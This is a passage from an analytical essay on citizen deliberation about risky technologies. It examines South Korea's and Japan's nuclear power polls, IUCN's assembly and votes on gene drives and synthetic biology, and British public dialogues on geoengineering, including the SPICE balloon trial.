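The committee surveyed participants four times, starting with the telephone survey. Support for finishing the reactors rose gradually (Isozaki, 2018, *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*). The largest visible change came during the final weekend, when the number of undecided participants fell from about 130 in the third survey, taken as the meeting began, to about 13 in the fourth (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019, *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*). The official result of 59.5% to 40.5% includes no undecided participants, so the last question presumably made everyone choose.

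The final margin was about 90 people. About 117 participants made up their minds that weekend, enough to have reversed the result if nearly all of them had opposed resuming construction. Most of the previously undecided participants chose to resume it.

On the future of nuclear power in general, 53.2% wanted to reduce its use, 35.5% wanted to keep it at the current level and 9.7% wanted to expand it. The published percentages don't establish The Diplomat's conclusion that a majority wanted both to finish the reactors and to cut back nuclear power. The 59.5% who wanted to finish the reactors and the 53.2% who wanted to reduce nuclear power must overlap by at least 12.7% of participants, or about 60 people, but the overlap could be as high as 53.2%.

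It is consistent to support both finishing the reactors and reducing nuclear power. Money already spent is not in itself a reason to continue, but finishing a partly built reactor costs less than building a new one. Isozaki suggests that participants wanted less nuclear power but thought renewable energy could not replace it quickly enough. In The Dissolve's *nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, a critic who supported Moon's phase-out blamed the result on the question the government had asked.

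Moon accepted both answers. He restarted the work and said that the government would allow no more new reactors. The ban did not last. In a poll that Asia Economy reported in January 2026 (*Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*), about 90% of South Koreans called nuclear power necessary and 70% wanted planned new plants to go ahead.

### What changed Korean minds?

Participants became better informed, but the effect of learning depended on their politics, and overall learning deepened the political divide over the reactors. *How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020) used logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of an outcome, to study who moved towards each answer. Education, income, sex, political ideology and gains in knowledge helped predict who moved towards stopping construction. The significant predictors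 of moving towards resuming it were education, age and ideology.

This finding conflicts with the expectation that better information brings people together. Participants may still have reasoned well, because people with different values can draw different conclusions from the same new fact. Someone who learns that nuclear power is cheap but leaves waste for thousands of years could use that to argue for or against it. But participants may also have remembered whatever suited them, and it is impossible to tell from a rise in knowledge scores which explanation is right.

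Forming an opinion may also work differently from changing one. *공론조사의 의견 변경 메커니즘* (2019), a master's thesis from Seoul National University on why people change their minds in deliberative polls, found that learning helped explain why undecided people took a side, but not why others switched sides. Switching depended more on the setting of the discussion.

*Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes* (2023) also used logistic models to examine individual parts of the process. Participants who found the process more useful were more likely to change their answer, and small-group discussion had a particularly strong influence. The process as a whole did not favour either side, but the televised debate worked in favour of stopping construction and the expert debate in favour of resuming it.

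The evidence doesn't show that organisers could have changed the verdict by holding more of one kind of debate, because nobody randomly assigned participants to watch one debate and miss the other. A person already coming to favour stopping construction might have found the televised debate more useful because of that view.

Kim and colleagues, who work at a graduate school for nuclear engineers, found that people who cared most about safety and the environment tended to oppose construction, while those who cared most about cost and a stable electricity supply tended to support it. Most priorities barely changed during the final weekend, even as undecided participants made up their minds, except for the importance people gave to the effect on regional and national industry. The meeting therefore seems mainly to have helped people decide which answer fitted what they already cared about.

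### Did the last speech matter?

*Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) claims that a recency effect shaped the Korean results. Chul Min Kim and Man-Sung Yim, of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, presented the paper at a meeting of the Korean Nuclear Society, which had campaigned for the reactors.

The final survey asked participants in their own words what the government should do if construction resumed and what it should do if construction stopped. Kim and Yim sorted the answers into 1,239 keywords, of which 189 concerned local residents, companies or land. This surprised them because the poll had barely covered compensation or relocation; they found only about five seconds on the subject, in one online lecture. But in their final presentation, shortly before the last survey, the opponents of construction described people living near an existing plant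 who were demanding to move because of radioactive contamination. Kim and Yim concluded that this account had deeply influenced the answers.

The timing is suggestive, but the evidence is weak because the study had no comparison group that missed the speech and no earlier answers to the same questions. The figures are also better explained by the jobs and payments residents stood to lose if the government cancelled the project, which participants could have thought of without any speech. The speech was about people harmed by nuclear plants, so it should have increased calls for compensation if construction went ahead. Yet compensation for residents came up only 19 times under what to do if construction went ahead, compared with 71 times under what to do if it stopped.

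Even if the speech influenced these answers, the side that gave it still lost the vote. Kim and Yim also don't establish that the opponents spoke last, since both sides presented in each session. Laboratory experiments give better reasons to worry about recency effects than this study does.

### The spent fuel poll, with one side missing

South Korea held another deliberative exercise in 2020, on what to do with used reactor fuel. Part of it concerned the Wolseong nuclear plant, which was running out of storage and might have had to shut down reactors in 2022. Moon Chaeseok reported in *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown* that 81.4% of the local participants backed more temporary storage.

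This time the opponents of nuclear power largely stayed out. The committee's chairman, Jeong Jeong-hwa, resigned and called deliberation without them "a tilted playing field", according to Asia Economy's *Expansion Deliberation Process, 150 Citizen Participants OT on 27th*. Moon Chaeseok's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*, also in Asia Economy, reports critics' objection that the organisers had excluded people from the neighbouring city of Ulsan. It also reports the committee's reply, which denied any distortion and said that Ulsan's civic groups had boycotted the process.

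*Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes* found that the spent fuel deliberation, unlike the one on Shin-Kori, pushed people in one direction, towards building the temporary storage. One would expect this if one side's best advocates were absent. But the practical case for building it was also strong, because the fuel already existed and had to be stored somewhere. A balanced process might also have produced a majority for it.

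Participants' ratings could not reveal the problem. In the national part of the exercise, 92.6% said the expert presentations had helped them, and correct answers on energy imports rose from 48.2% to 68.5%, according to Asia Economy's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"*. People can learn a great deal from a one-sided set of speakers and be pleased with it, because they cannot notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it.

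### Japan moves towards zero

In Japan, support for ending nuclear power rose from 33% in the telephone survey to 47% after the discussions, while support for the highest option stayed at 13%, according to *Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions*. These figures count only people who backed one option over the others. People who favoured several options, or none, formed a separate group.

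In *公共的討議は、「代表性」の確保に成功したか*, a statistical study of whether the deliberation was representative, Kinoshita and Tanaka consider the press reports one-sided for this reason. Participants had also scored each option from 0 to 10, and the change in support for the zero option looks smaller if support means a score of 6 or more.

| Survey | For zero | Neutral | Against zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, July | 59.6% | 21.1% | 18.9% |
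| Start of the meeting | 60.4% | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| End of the meeting | 67.4% | 14.0% | 18.6% |

Most participants therefore liked the zero option before they read or heard anything from the organisers. The gains in support came from the neutral group, and opposition hardly changed. A difference as large as the one between the last two surveys would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so it is only moderately strong evidence of a real shift. But the test treated the two surveys as if different people had answered them, and comparing each person's two answers would probably have been more sensitive.

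Kinoshita and Tanaka call the shift group polarisation. Their measure, Somers' d, was 0.085 for the zero option, meaning that a later score was 8.5 percentage points more likely to be above an earlier one than below it. But good arguments for the zero option would have had the same effect. To show polarisation, they would need to know whether groups that leaned towards the zero option moved further than groups that didn't, but the organisers did not publish the group discussions.

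The same study offers better evidence that participants were reasoning about the options. The correlation between valuing safety and supporting a zero nuclear share rose from 0.31 in July to 0.40 by the end. Valuing low costs was correlated with supporting the highest nuclear share, but only weakly, at 0.20. That correlation had already appeared before the meeting, so it may have come from the briefing booklet or from the switch from a telephone survey to a written one.

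The participants were not a good sample of the public. In the telephone survey, 34.8% of all respondents opposed the highest nuclear share, compared with 45.7% of those who later attended. The government's review panel nevertheless concluded from the poll and the rest of the debate that at least half of citizens wanted a society without nuclear power. White notes that nearly 90% of 89,124 written comments also favoured a phase-out, although the commenters were self-selected. In September the government adopted a plan to end nuclear power in the 2030s, but it lost the next election and its successor reversed the policy.

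### Why did opinion move in opposite directions?

*Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy* (Matsui, 2020) compares the two polls. In Japan, the participants were far less representative, interest groups had no part in the process, and the government was much less committed to the result. These differences are good reasons to trust the Korean poll more, but they don't directly explain why opinion moved in opposite directions.

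The Fukushima accident explains the Japanese participants' initial views better than it explains how those views changed, because they already knew about the accident when the organisers telephoned them in July. It could still have made later arguments about safety more persuasive. South Korea had also had a recent warning, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in 2016, the most powerful on record there.

The question each panel was asked probably mattered more. The Japanese were choosing a target 18 years away, which left time to build replacements, while the Koreans had to decide at once whether to abandon two particular reactors. When the Koreans answered a question more like Japan's, about the long-term use of nuclear power, most wanted less of it, and Matsui reports that support for a phase-out grew in Korea too. They had read the same sourcebook and heard the same speakers for both questions,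 so neither can explain why their two answers differed.

The materials and witnesses may also have contributed to the difference between the countries. Japan's booklet put the cost of nuclear power at 9 yen or more per kilowatt-hour, up from an official 5.9 yen before the accident, and said the cost of the Fukushima accident could raise it further. That may have weakened one of the main arguments for keeping the reactors. But the Japanese speakers held fairly mixed views, and the four on the second day included one who favoured zero, one who favoured 15% and one who favoured the highest share. South Korea's pro-construction side had an organised campaign behind it, whereas no interest group presented its case in Japan. Because the two polls differed in all these ways, comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered.

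### Accidents and earthquake faults

The Koreans had several reasons to consider a severe accident. Almost 4 million people lived within 30 kilometres of the Shin-Kori site, The Diplomat reports, compared with 160,000 around Fukushima. An accident at Shin-Kori would have to be about 25 times less likely than one at Fukushima to endanger the same number of people on average. Four active faults lay within 40 kilometres of the site. The operator said its plants could withstand earthquakes, while an environmental group said they were designed for a magnitude of 6.9 when the country could experience 7.5. A magnitude 7.5 earthquake releases about eight times as much energy as a magnitude 6.9.

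To estimate the probability of a disaster, which none of these figures gives, a participant would need to know how often such an earthquake is likely to strike near the plant and how likely it would then be to cause a large release of radiation. Two experts could agree on the map of the faults and still disagree about both. Suppose one expects a dangerous earthquake every 10,000 years, with a 1 in 10 chance of a release. The risk over 60 years of operation is then about 1 in 1,700. If the other expects one every 1,000 years, with an even chance of a release, the risk is about 1 in 33.

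In Japan, too, participants asked about faults and accidents. One group mentioned that some plants were said to stand on active faults and asked whether Japan's reactors were really safe. Another asked whether the earthquake, as well as the tsunami, had damaged the Fukushima plant. Several of their questions on the first day included the word "really", even when the booklet already gave an official answer. Participants seem to have wanted to know whether they could believe the official assurances more than they wanted a probability.

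That is a sensible thing to test after an accident that officials had failed to prevent, but it doesn't show how large participants thought the risk was. The Koreans rated the importance of safety at 6.7 out of 7 on average, but someone who puts the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 100 might give the same rating as someone who puts it at 1 in a million. Kinoshita and Tanaka note that, apart from a knowledge quiz, the Japanese questionnaire did not ask people for factual judgements. If organisers had asked how likely a severe accident was, before and after the discussion, researchers could have checked whether people who thought it more likely voted differently.

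### The five tests

Both polls did reasonably well at helping participants understand why experts disagreed, and one exchange in Japan was particularly useful. A group asked whether the booklet gave the true cost of nuclear power. Akira Yamaguchi, a nuclear engineer, called the figure the most accurate available, but Hitoshi Yoshioka, a historian of science, said people should not trust it. Both accepted that it was uncertain. Participants could see that the disagreement was largely about how far to rely on the best available estimate.

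Neither poll shows whether people responded sensibly to both probability and stakes, because neither varied the risk estimates. Most of the Koreans still voted to finish the reactors, so concern about safety did not alone decide the outcome.

Japanese participants questioned the experts more freely than the format was designed to allow. At least a third of the 20 groups challenged the three options, for instance by asking why they couldn't choose zero nuclear power by 2050. In Korea the advocates answered each other directly. This helps novices see which objections go unanswered, but the two-minute limit left little time to follow up.

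The Korean advice suited the uncertainty fairly well. Along with the two reactors, participants wanted stronger safety measures, more investment in renewable energy and a plan for spent fuel. But these requests came after the vote to build, and construction did not depend on them. A working reactor also creates waste and a small risk of an accident for decades. Japan's target was easier to reverse, and the next government soon reversed it.

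A second Korean poll run in the same way would very probably have produced the same majority, because support for resuming construction was 9.5 percentage points above half and the margin of error for 471 people is about 4.4 points. Japan's review panel counted a 54.1% majority in its poll by including people who preferred the 15% option for 2030 but rejected nuclear power in the longer term. That majority was only 4.1 points above half, while the margin of error for 285 participants is nearly 6 points, even before allowing for the unrepresentative sample. These margins account for the choice of participants but not the choice of speakers, and neither government ran a second panel with different speakers.

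## Gene drives: the conservation union's assembly and public forums

A government can shut down a nuclear reactor it regrets approving, but it may not be able to stop a gene drive, which spreads a genetic change through a wild population. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If a release put an ordinary gene with no effect on survival on 1% of the relevant chromosomes in a population, its share would stay at about 1%. A perfect drive starting at 1% would reach 72% in seven generations and more than 99% in nine, assuming the animals mated at random and the drive did them no harm.

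Scientists hope to use gene drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes, stop mosquitoes carrying malaria, or get rid of invasive rats. Real drives are less efficient than ideal ones, but a small release could still have large effects, and the animals could carry the drive across borders. Some designs should die out after a while, but a self-sustaining drive might keep spreading, so a panel can't simply advise starting small and stopping if something goes wrong.

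### What the experts disagree about

The sharpest public dispute took place in the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members are governments, conservation groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations. In October 2025 they voted on a proposal, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems*, which describes such engineering as irreversible and its effects as unforeseeable. *Innovation Wins* (2025), from Revive & Restore, a group that funds genetic projects in conservation, takes the opposing view. It argues that more than a million species face extinction and that conservationists should ask which consequences they want instead of dwelling on unintended ones.

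Developers think regulators can assess each proposal before a release, while critics doubt that anyone can foresee how a whole ecosystem will respond. The two sides also compare a release with different alternatives. If the alternative is an undisturbed forest, taking even a small risk looks reckless, but if rats are about to wipe out the forest's last ground-nesting birds, doing nothing is dangerous too. Some critics would object even to a drive that worked perfectly. Joann Sy, a scientific adviser to a French pollinator charity, argues in Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* that making genetic engineering a normal part of managing wild ecosystems would change the ethos of conservation.

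GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) reports that more than 100 scientists signed an open letter urging IUCN to keep gene editing available, while more than 100 scientists and conservation experts supported another letter backing the moratorium. Counting the scientists on each side therefore doesn't settle the matter.

### Fifteen conservation professionals

IUCN had tried to prepare for this dispute by convening what it called a citizens' assembly on synthetic biology, a broad term for redesigning living things, including with gene drives. IUCN (2024) describes the aim as giving a voice to the "silent majority" of its members, who had not taken a side.

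The participants were conservation professionals and officials, not ordinary citizens. They worked for bodies such as the US State Department, the Finnish Environment Institute, a Canadian zoological society and the parks service of the Australian state of Victoria. They didn't need to know anything about synthetic biology, so many may have been novices in genetics. The group was also far smaller than a normal citizens' assembly. IUCN chose them from its own membership because its members would vote on the policy. That is sensible for a union, but it makes the result weak evidence of how the public would judge a gene drive.

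In May 2023 IUCN used a lottery to select one government member and one civil society member from each of eight regions, and asked for equal numbers of women and men. Ten organisations declined, and IUCN replaced them with the next ones on the randomly ordered list. Each organisation chose its own representative, so only the organisations were selected at random. One of the 16 participants could not attend the final meeting, which left Central and South America without its government representative.

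The lottery did not account for opinions about synthetic biology. IUCN believed that few conservationists were strongly for or against it. If 5% of members were strongly opposed, almost half of random groups of 15 would include none of them. Such a group would hear the strongest objections only if the trainers presented them.

### Who trained them

IUCN hired the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology, an intergovernmental research body, and a firm called One Planet Solutions as trainers and facilitators. The two organisations surveyed the participants about what they needed to learn, designed a training week in Nairobi in November 2023, and drew up the agenda for the week of deliberation in Bangkok in January 2024.

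IUCN refused money from companies and campaigning organisations to guard against financial conflicts. The German government and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation paid for the policy work. This does not address a bias that a whole profession might share, which Goldman thought novices would find much harder to detect than a financial conflict. For example, people who work in genetic engineering may sincerely believe that good regulation can manage most of its risks.

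The survey before the training contained five short case studies, and in all of them the engineered organism had its main intended effect. Modified mosquitoes reduced the number of malaria carriers, for example, and bacteria helped frogs resist a deadly fungus. Only one case, about drought-resistant maize that attracted insect pests, described an obvious unwanted effect. The questions also covered how a sudden fall in mosquito numbers might affect an ecosystem, and the survey was for assessing training needs, not for providing the training. Still, a case in which a drive spread into a neighbouring country and could not be recalled would have introduced the central worry better.

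Participants may also have borrowed language from their trainers. They recommended that risk assessors use "problem formulation", a technical term for working out which harms to look for and how they could occur. The trainers came from the centre's regulatory science group, where people use such terms every day, although some of the officials may have known the term already. A course in regulation could lead people to think mostly about how to assess a release and less about whether anyone should engineer wild species at all.

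The training does not appear to have made participants enthusiastic about gene drives, since they recommended precaution throughout. IUCN could have tested for subtler effects by having a different team teach a second group of members, perhaps a team that included an ecologist opposed to releases.

### A rule for cases of doubt

IUCN later praised the assembly for producing 80 recommendations, but the 80 items comprise 12 values, 27 principles and 41 recommendations in the ordinary sense. Participants voted anonymously on each item and agreed unanimously on all but two, neither of which concerned risk assessment. The near-unanimity is less impressive than it sounds, because people on both sides of the argument can support transparency, fairness and good data.

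Their rule for doubtful cases, which they called "Pro Natura", was more substantial. Under this rule, when there is doubt about releasing a product of synthetic biology, decision-makers should look for the alternatives least harmful to nature and should not release the product if the possible harm is excessive compared with the benefits.

The rule is hardest to apply when uncertainty is greatest, because judging whether a harm is excessive requires estimating its size and likelihood, and experts may disagree about those estimates. The participants also agreed that uncertainty should not "unduly delay" a release when action is urgent. Suppose rats will drive an island bird to extinction within five years, and ecologists need ten years to find out whether a gene drive would be safe. Doubt about the drive is a reason to wait, but the bird would die out in the meantime, so either choice could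 be called the less harmful one.

The participants themselves disagreed about whether policymakers should follow the precautionary principle in full or needed only to recognise it. They eventually agreed on a text that left room for both views.

The assembly's members gave more practical advice on assessing risk. They wanted assessors to judge each use separately, estimate both the size and the likelihood of harm, and compare a release with other methods and with doing nothing. After a release, they wanted monitoring, early warning systems, and ways to contain or reverse the effects. Applied strictly, the requirement to be able to contain or reverse the effects would rule out many self-sustaining gene drives. But the assembly never drew that conclusion, and its recommendations don't mention gene drives. It had advised IUCN not to name particular technologies in its definition, so that the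 policy would not go out of date.

### Two votes in Abu Dhabi

IUCN's members adopted a policy on synthetic biology at their congress on 14 October 2025 and rejected the proposed moratorium the next day, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025). Truthdig reports that the policy passed with 88% in favour and the moratorium failed by one vote.

Supporters of the moratorium had softened it considerably by then. It still allowed research in containment, and an alternative title called it a "precautionary deferment". Members passed five amendments before the final vote, but IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) records the motion as not approved.

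In the account published by IUCN (2025), Bibiana Sucre calls the assembly "a crucial, starting input" to the policy. She chaired the group of IUCN councillors overseeing the assembly, so she was praising a process she had helped to run. After the assembly, a separate working group drafted the policy, and IUCN's members sent in more than 800 comments over two rounds of review.

The texts are better evidence. The policy that IUCN (2025) adopted has 13 principles, and the first ten come from a resolution that predates the assembly. The other three concern fairness and transparency, case-by-case assessment, and precaution. All three match ideas in the assembly's report. Under the principle on precaution, decision-makers should consider "In Dubio Pro Natura" ("in doubt, favour nature"). The assembly may well have helped get these three principles into the policy. But environmental lawyers already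 used the Latin principle, and an international agreement on biosafety already required case-by-case assessment, so the drafters could have reached the same wording without the assembly.

On several points the policy is weaker than the assembly's advice or differs from it.

| Subject | Assembly | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about a release | Choose the least harmful alternatives | Consider the principle of favouring nature |
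| Urgent cases | Do not let uncertainty unduly delay action | Consider the implications of inaction |
| Definition of synthetic biology | Write one for conservation | Use the existing United Nations definition |
| Local communities | Proceed only if they support it | Apply the principle of informed consent, consistently with national law |
| Patents and similar rights | Open access for conservation uses | Rights should not work against conservation |

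The definition had been one of the two points without unanimous support in Bangkok. One participant thought that IUCN should not write its own, and IUCN adopted that position in the final policy.

The assembly contributed much less to the decision on the moratorium. If roughly the same members voted both times, and the moratorium got about half the votes, then at least 38% of them supported both motions. For these members, a policy of careful assessment was compatible with a pause on releases. The *Outcome Statement* (2025) from the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which welcomed the policy, also describes it as "not a blanket endorsement". The assembly had set out how to assess releases but not whether to pause them, which left the most divisive question open. The margin was one vote, so a clear recommendation either way might have changed the result.

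### What ordinary people said

Between December 2018 and April 2019, researchers at the University of California held 13 online focus groups on gene drives with ordinary California residents from a national survey panel. The researchers were part of a team developing gene drives for *Aedes aegypti*, a mosquito that carries dengue and Zika, with money from the US Department of Defense's research agency. They grouped participants by education and by whether the mosquito lived in their county. Participants typed their comments in English during 90-minute sessions.

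Four narrated slideshows explained the technology, starting with engineered sterile males and ending with a comparison of different kinds of gene drive. The researchers looked for existing videos with contrasting views but found none that covered the details they wanted, so they wrote their own. Social scientists drafted the script. The geneticists and agency staff objected that it left out important technical details, so the social scientists and geneticists rewrote it together. They tried to use only the 3,000 most common English words.

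Many participants found the slideshows interesting and informative, but some seemed confused or overwhelmed after the last and most technical one. Participants also raised risks that the slideshows had not directly addressed, which is encouraging because it suggests that people can see gaps in material written by a technology's developers. However, they couldn't judge how likely a risk was just by noticing that it was missing, and they had no independent ecologist to ask. The researchers wanted feedback on their designs and did not ask for a verdict on a release.

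Science museums in the United States have also run a forum on whether to engineer mosquitoes. Visitors can discuss the choice seriously, but those who attend are probably more interested in science than the general public.

In New Zealand, participants were asked for something closer to a decision. *National Conversations on Genetic Technologies for Environmental Purposes* (McEntee, Medvecky and colleagues, 2024) describes work with 376 people, including 43 small groups that deliberated on 69 scenarios between them. The groups considered four environmental problems and had to agree which tools they wanted the country to use, and with what safeguards.

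The groups' answers varied with the problem. Almost half decisively supported using gene silencing, which switches off a gene without altering the organism's DNA, against a fungal disease of trees. Some strongly supported gene editing to control invasive pines, or at least more research into it. Support for gene silencing against a parasite of honeybees was mostly tentative. The groups overwhelmingly called for great caution about a gene drive for rats, although they agreed that rats were a serious pest and saw possible benefits for animal welfare. They worried about the many unknowns and about who would regulate and control the technology.

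This is some evidence that people respond to the particular risk rather than accepting or rejecting all genetic technologies. But the scenarios differed in too many ways to show that the drive itself caused the caution. One involved rats and the other pines, and McEntee and colleagues found that whether the target was an animal or a plant mattered more to people than the technology did. To isolate the drive's effect, researchers could have asked some groups about a gene drive for rats and others about an engineered rat whose altered gene would die out after a few generations.

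The groups generally trusted scientists but were suspicious of companies that might profit. They were more willing to consider genetic tools when a problem seemed urgent, though some people disagreed with how the problem was described. For example, some saw the invasive pines as an opportunity.

A Māori research network ran a separate part of the project with its own survey and discussions, including one about using a gene drive to make possums infertile. Participants stressed *whakapapa*, the lines of descent that connect people with other living things, and wanted each community's customary procedures followed. Even if a regulator showed that a drive was ecologically harmless, that might not answer the objection that it interfered with those relationships.

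No randomly selected lay jury appears to have ruled on an actual gene drive release. IUCN held its lottery among organisations rather than citizens. The California groups came from a representative survey panel, but nobody asked them for a ruling. The New Zealand groups reached decisions, but on hypothetical scenarios, and they were not a random sample of the country. IUCN's report cites a 2021 Australian citizens' jury on genome editing, but that jury considered editing human genes, which raises quite different questions from altering a wild species.

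### Local consent or a wider public?

Even a well-run jury would face the problem of whose agreement counts. The Cambridge board of 1976 could speak only for one city, although an epidemic would have spread beyond it. A self-sustaining gene drive makes the problem harder because it is designed to spread.

Bioethicists debated local consent to gene drive releases in a collection of essays that the Hastings Center, an American research institute, published in 2021. The case for local consent is that the people who live with a release have the most to gain or lose, know the land, and may have good reasons to distrust outsiders who want to experiment on it. Indigenous organisations made a similar argument before the IUCN votes. Grist reports that they wanted consultation rules, including free, prior and informed consent, in place before anyone considered research applications. A wider public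 might ignore or outvote these communities.

The case for wider deliberation is that a village can't consent on behalf of a neighboring country. Many people who will never see the mosquitoes also have a legitimate interest in whether humans deliberately eliminate a wild species. Local people may also depend on the developer for information, jobs or health care, making it harder for them to refuse.

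Events in Africa have made the question more pressing. According to Grist, a nonprofit released 16,000 genetically modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso in August 2025, and the authorities shut the project down a week later. The mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive. The national government had the final say, whatever the nearby villages thought. SciDev.Net's *Malaria control* (2026) reports that gene drive research is getting closer to Africa, where it is still unclear who will control the risks and write the rules.

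In 2020, the political theorist John Dryzek and his colleagues proposed a global citizens' assembly on genome editing, made up of at least 100 ordinary people from around the world. The assembly would include people from countries that a drive might reach, and no single government or developer would control the result. But seats would be hard to allocate fairly. If organisers allocated 100 seats by population, Africa would get about 18, although around 95% of malaria deaths occur there, and Burkina Faso would probably get none. The other 82 or so members could reject a malaria drive with little effect on their own lives, or approve one whose ecological risks would fall mostly on other people.

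Giving every affected community a veto would protect people from this, but it could block almost any self-sustaining drive. If a drive would spread through 20 communities, and each independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is only 36%. With 100 communities, it is below 1%. IUCN's assembly recommended going ahead only with the support of Indigenous peoples and local communities, but it didn't say how to count them or what to do if neighbours disagreed. Agreement would be easier to reach on a drive designed to die out within a few generations, because fewer communities would have to agree and a mistake should not last as long.

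## Solar geoengineering and asteroid defence: forums on planetary risks

Solar geoengineering is a group of proposals for cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the best-known version, aircraft would release sulphate particles (aerosols) into the stratosphere, which could affect every country at once. Other versions would brighten ocean clouds with sea salt, whiten roofs or put mirrors in space. Nobody has tried any of these on a scale that would cool the planet, so panels have had to judge them from climate models, volcanic eruptions and expert opinion.

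### Possible catastrophes on both sides

Aerosols would offset warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it. They also fall out of the air, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. If that stopped, the climate would return within one to two decades to nearly the state it would have been in without them, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2026). If the aerosols had been offsetting 1°C of warming, the planet would then warm by 0.5 to 1°C per decade, roughly two to four times the recent rate.

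The United Nations (2025) warns that this "termination shock" could abruptly drive thousands of species extinct. Aerosols might also cool one region while causing floods or drought in another, and there is no international framework for managing the tensions that would follow.

But refusing to use solar geoengineering has dangers too. An editorial, *Solar radiation modification is risky, but so is rejecting it*, argues that every tenth of a degree of warming does more harm and makes the climate more likely to pass a tipping point, after which large changes may be irreversible. Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification* (2026) lists three open letters from researchers. One, with 500 signatories, calls for an international agreement not to use the technology, while the other two, with 142 and 110 signatories, favour more research.

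A panel on solar geoengineering has no obviously safe answer, because the planet keeps warming while the panel deliberates. Cambridge, by contrast, was no worse off while it paused its gene-splicing experiments in 1976.

### Eighty-five people and nine techniques

The first major public dialogue on geoengineering took place in Britain in early 2010. The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which funds much of the country's environmental science, wanted to know what people thought before it paid for research. Ipsos MORI's *Experiment Earth?* (2010) describes how 85 people in Birmingham, Cardiff and Cornwall met for two full days, a week apart. A smaller group from all three places met for a third day in Southampton. Participants considered nine techniques, some of which would remove carbon dioxide from the air instead of reflecting sunlight.

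| Technique | Support after day one | Support after day two |
|---|---|---|
| Planting forests | 93% | 91% |
| Capturing carbon dioxide from the air | 61% | 82% |
| Whitening clouds | 40% | 41% |
| Sulphate particles | 21% | 28% |
| White roofs | 29% | 17% |
| Mirrors in space | 13% | 13% |

Of these changes, only the rise for air capture was statistically significant. Participants preferred removing carbon dioxide because it dealt with the cause of the problem. That is a good reason, but some never understood that reflecting sunlight was not meant to remove carbon dioxide.

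Participants also wanted any technique to be reversible, and whitening clouds appealed to them partly because it seemed easy to turn off, since the ships could simply stop spraying. But if the spraying had been hiding a lot of warming, stopping it would be dangerous. Participants heard about this problem, which was one reason they preferred carbon removal. Asking whether this technology can be switched off is misleading unless someone also asks what happens next.

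On the first day, university scientists sat with participants and answered their questions. Organisers and a steering group of academics, officials, businesses and campaigning organisations had prepared briefing material on the advantages and disadvantages of each technique. Most of the moral arguments came on the second day in short films by five speakers, including an adviser from the aid charity CAFOD, so participants could not question the people making them.

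Ipsos MORI acknowledges that the scientists revealed their own opinions and probably influenced participants. The Southampton meeting took place at the National Oceanography Centre and included a tour and several ocean scientists. Participants there became more willing to consider adding iron or lime to the sea, and Ipsos MORI thinks the venue and the choice of scientists may have contributed.

By the end, participants supported laboratory work and limited trials, but did not support a large-scale field trial of any technique. They were more likely than the general public to be concerned about climate change (87%, compared with 71% in a national survey that year).

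### Volcanoes and emergencies

Corner, Parkhill and Pidgeon (2011), in *Experiment Earth?*, a review of the dialogue, criticised two ways in which its experts and facilitators had presented geoengineering, one of which was as a response to a climate emergency. In Southampton an expert asked a small group, "What if life gets so bad that we need an emergency solution", and whether it was not worth doing the research now. It is hard to say no to this question because it assumes that everything else has failed and that geoengineering would still work. Both assumptions are disputable. The briefing also listed the need for political will as a drawback of cutting emissions, although geoengineering would need it too.

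Experts also described geoengineering as something natural. They told participants that releasing sulphate particles was "no different to a volcano" and called machines for capturing carbon dioxide "artificial trees". One woman said she had worried that the particles were not very natural until the scientists explained that they were.

Volcanic eruptions show that sulphates cool the planet. But an eruption is a single event, whereas a geoengineering programme might have to continue for decades. Eruptions therefore provide little evidence about the effects of long use, or about what would happen if a government stopped paying for the programme. The fact that something is natural is also not much evidence that it is safe, since eruptions endanger people who live nearby.

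Corner and colleagues did not test whether either framing changed anyone's answer. Two of them had also taken part in the dialogue. They admit that the volcano might have put people off, since an eruption in Iceland was grounding flights across northern Europe at the time.

Two of the three reviewers ran the next set of workshops and deliberately left both framings out, which allows a rough comparison. Participants still brought up naturalness, and some disliked reflecting sunlight because it seemed unnatural, so the facilitators' framings are not the only source of the concern. But the comparison cannot show how much the framings matter, because the new workshops also dropped the cost estimates, covered fewer techniques and spent more of their time on risks and worries.

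### A balloon, a hose and some water

The new workshops dealt with a real decision. Researchers on the SPICE project were studying whether a balloon could hold up a 20-kilometre pipe to pump particles into the stratosphere. They wanted to test a 1-kilometre version that would spray only fresh water. The research councils withheld funding for the trial until a review panel had considered several kinds of evidence, including public opinion.

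Parkhill and Pidgeon (2011), in *Public Engagement on Geoengineering Research*, describe workshops with 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, each lasting a day and a half. The recruiters said only that the discussions would be about society's responses to climate change, so strong feelings about geoengineering could not affect who signed up. A climate researcher from outside the SPICE project answered general questions, and a SPICE engineer answered questions about the trial on the second day. A reviewer from Friends of the Earth Scotland helped check the materials, but the campaign groups that opposed the trial had no speaker at the workshops.

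*Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) reports that almost all the participants were willing to let the trial go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using aerosols to cool the planet. These answers are consistent, because the trial involved spraying water from a balloon, which poses almost no physical danger. In an open letter, the trial's opponents had objected mainly to where it might lead. They said it would distract from cutting emissions and signal that Britain was preparing for a much riskier course.

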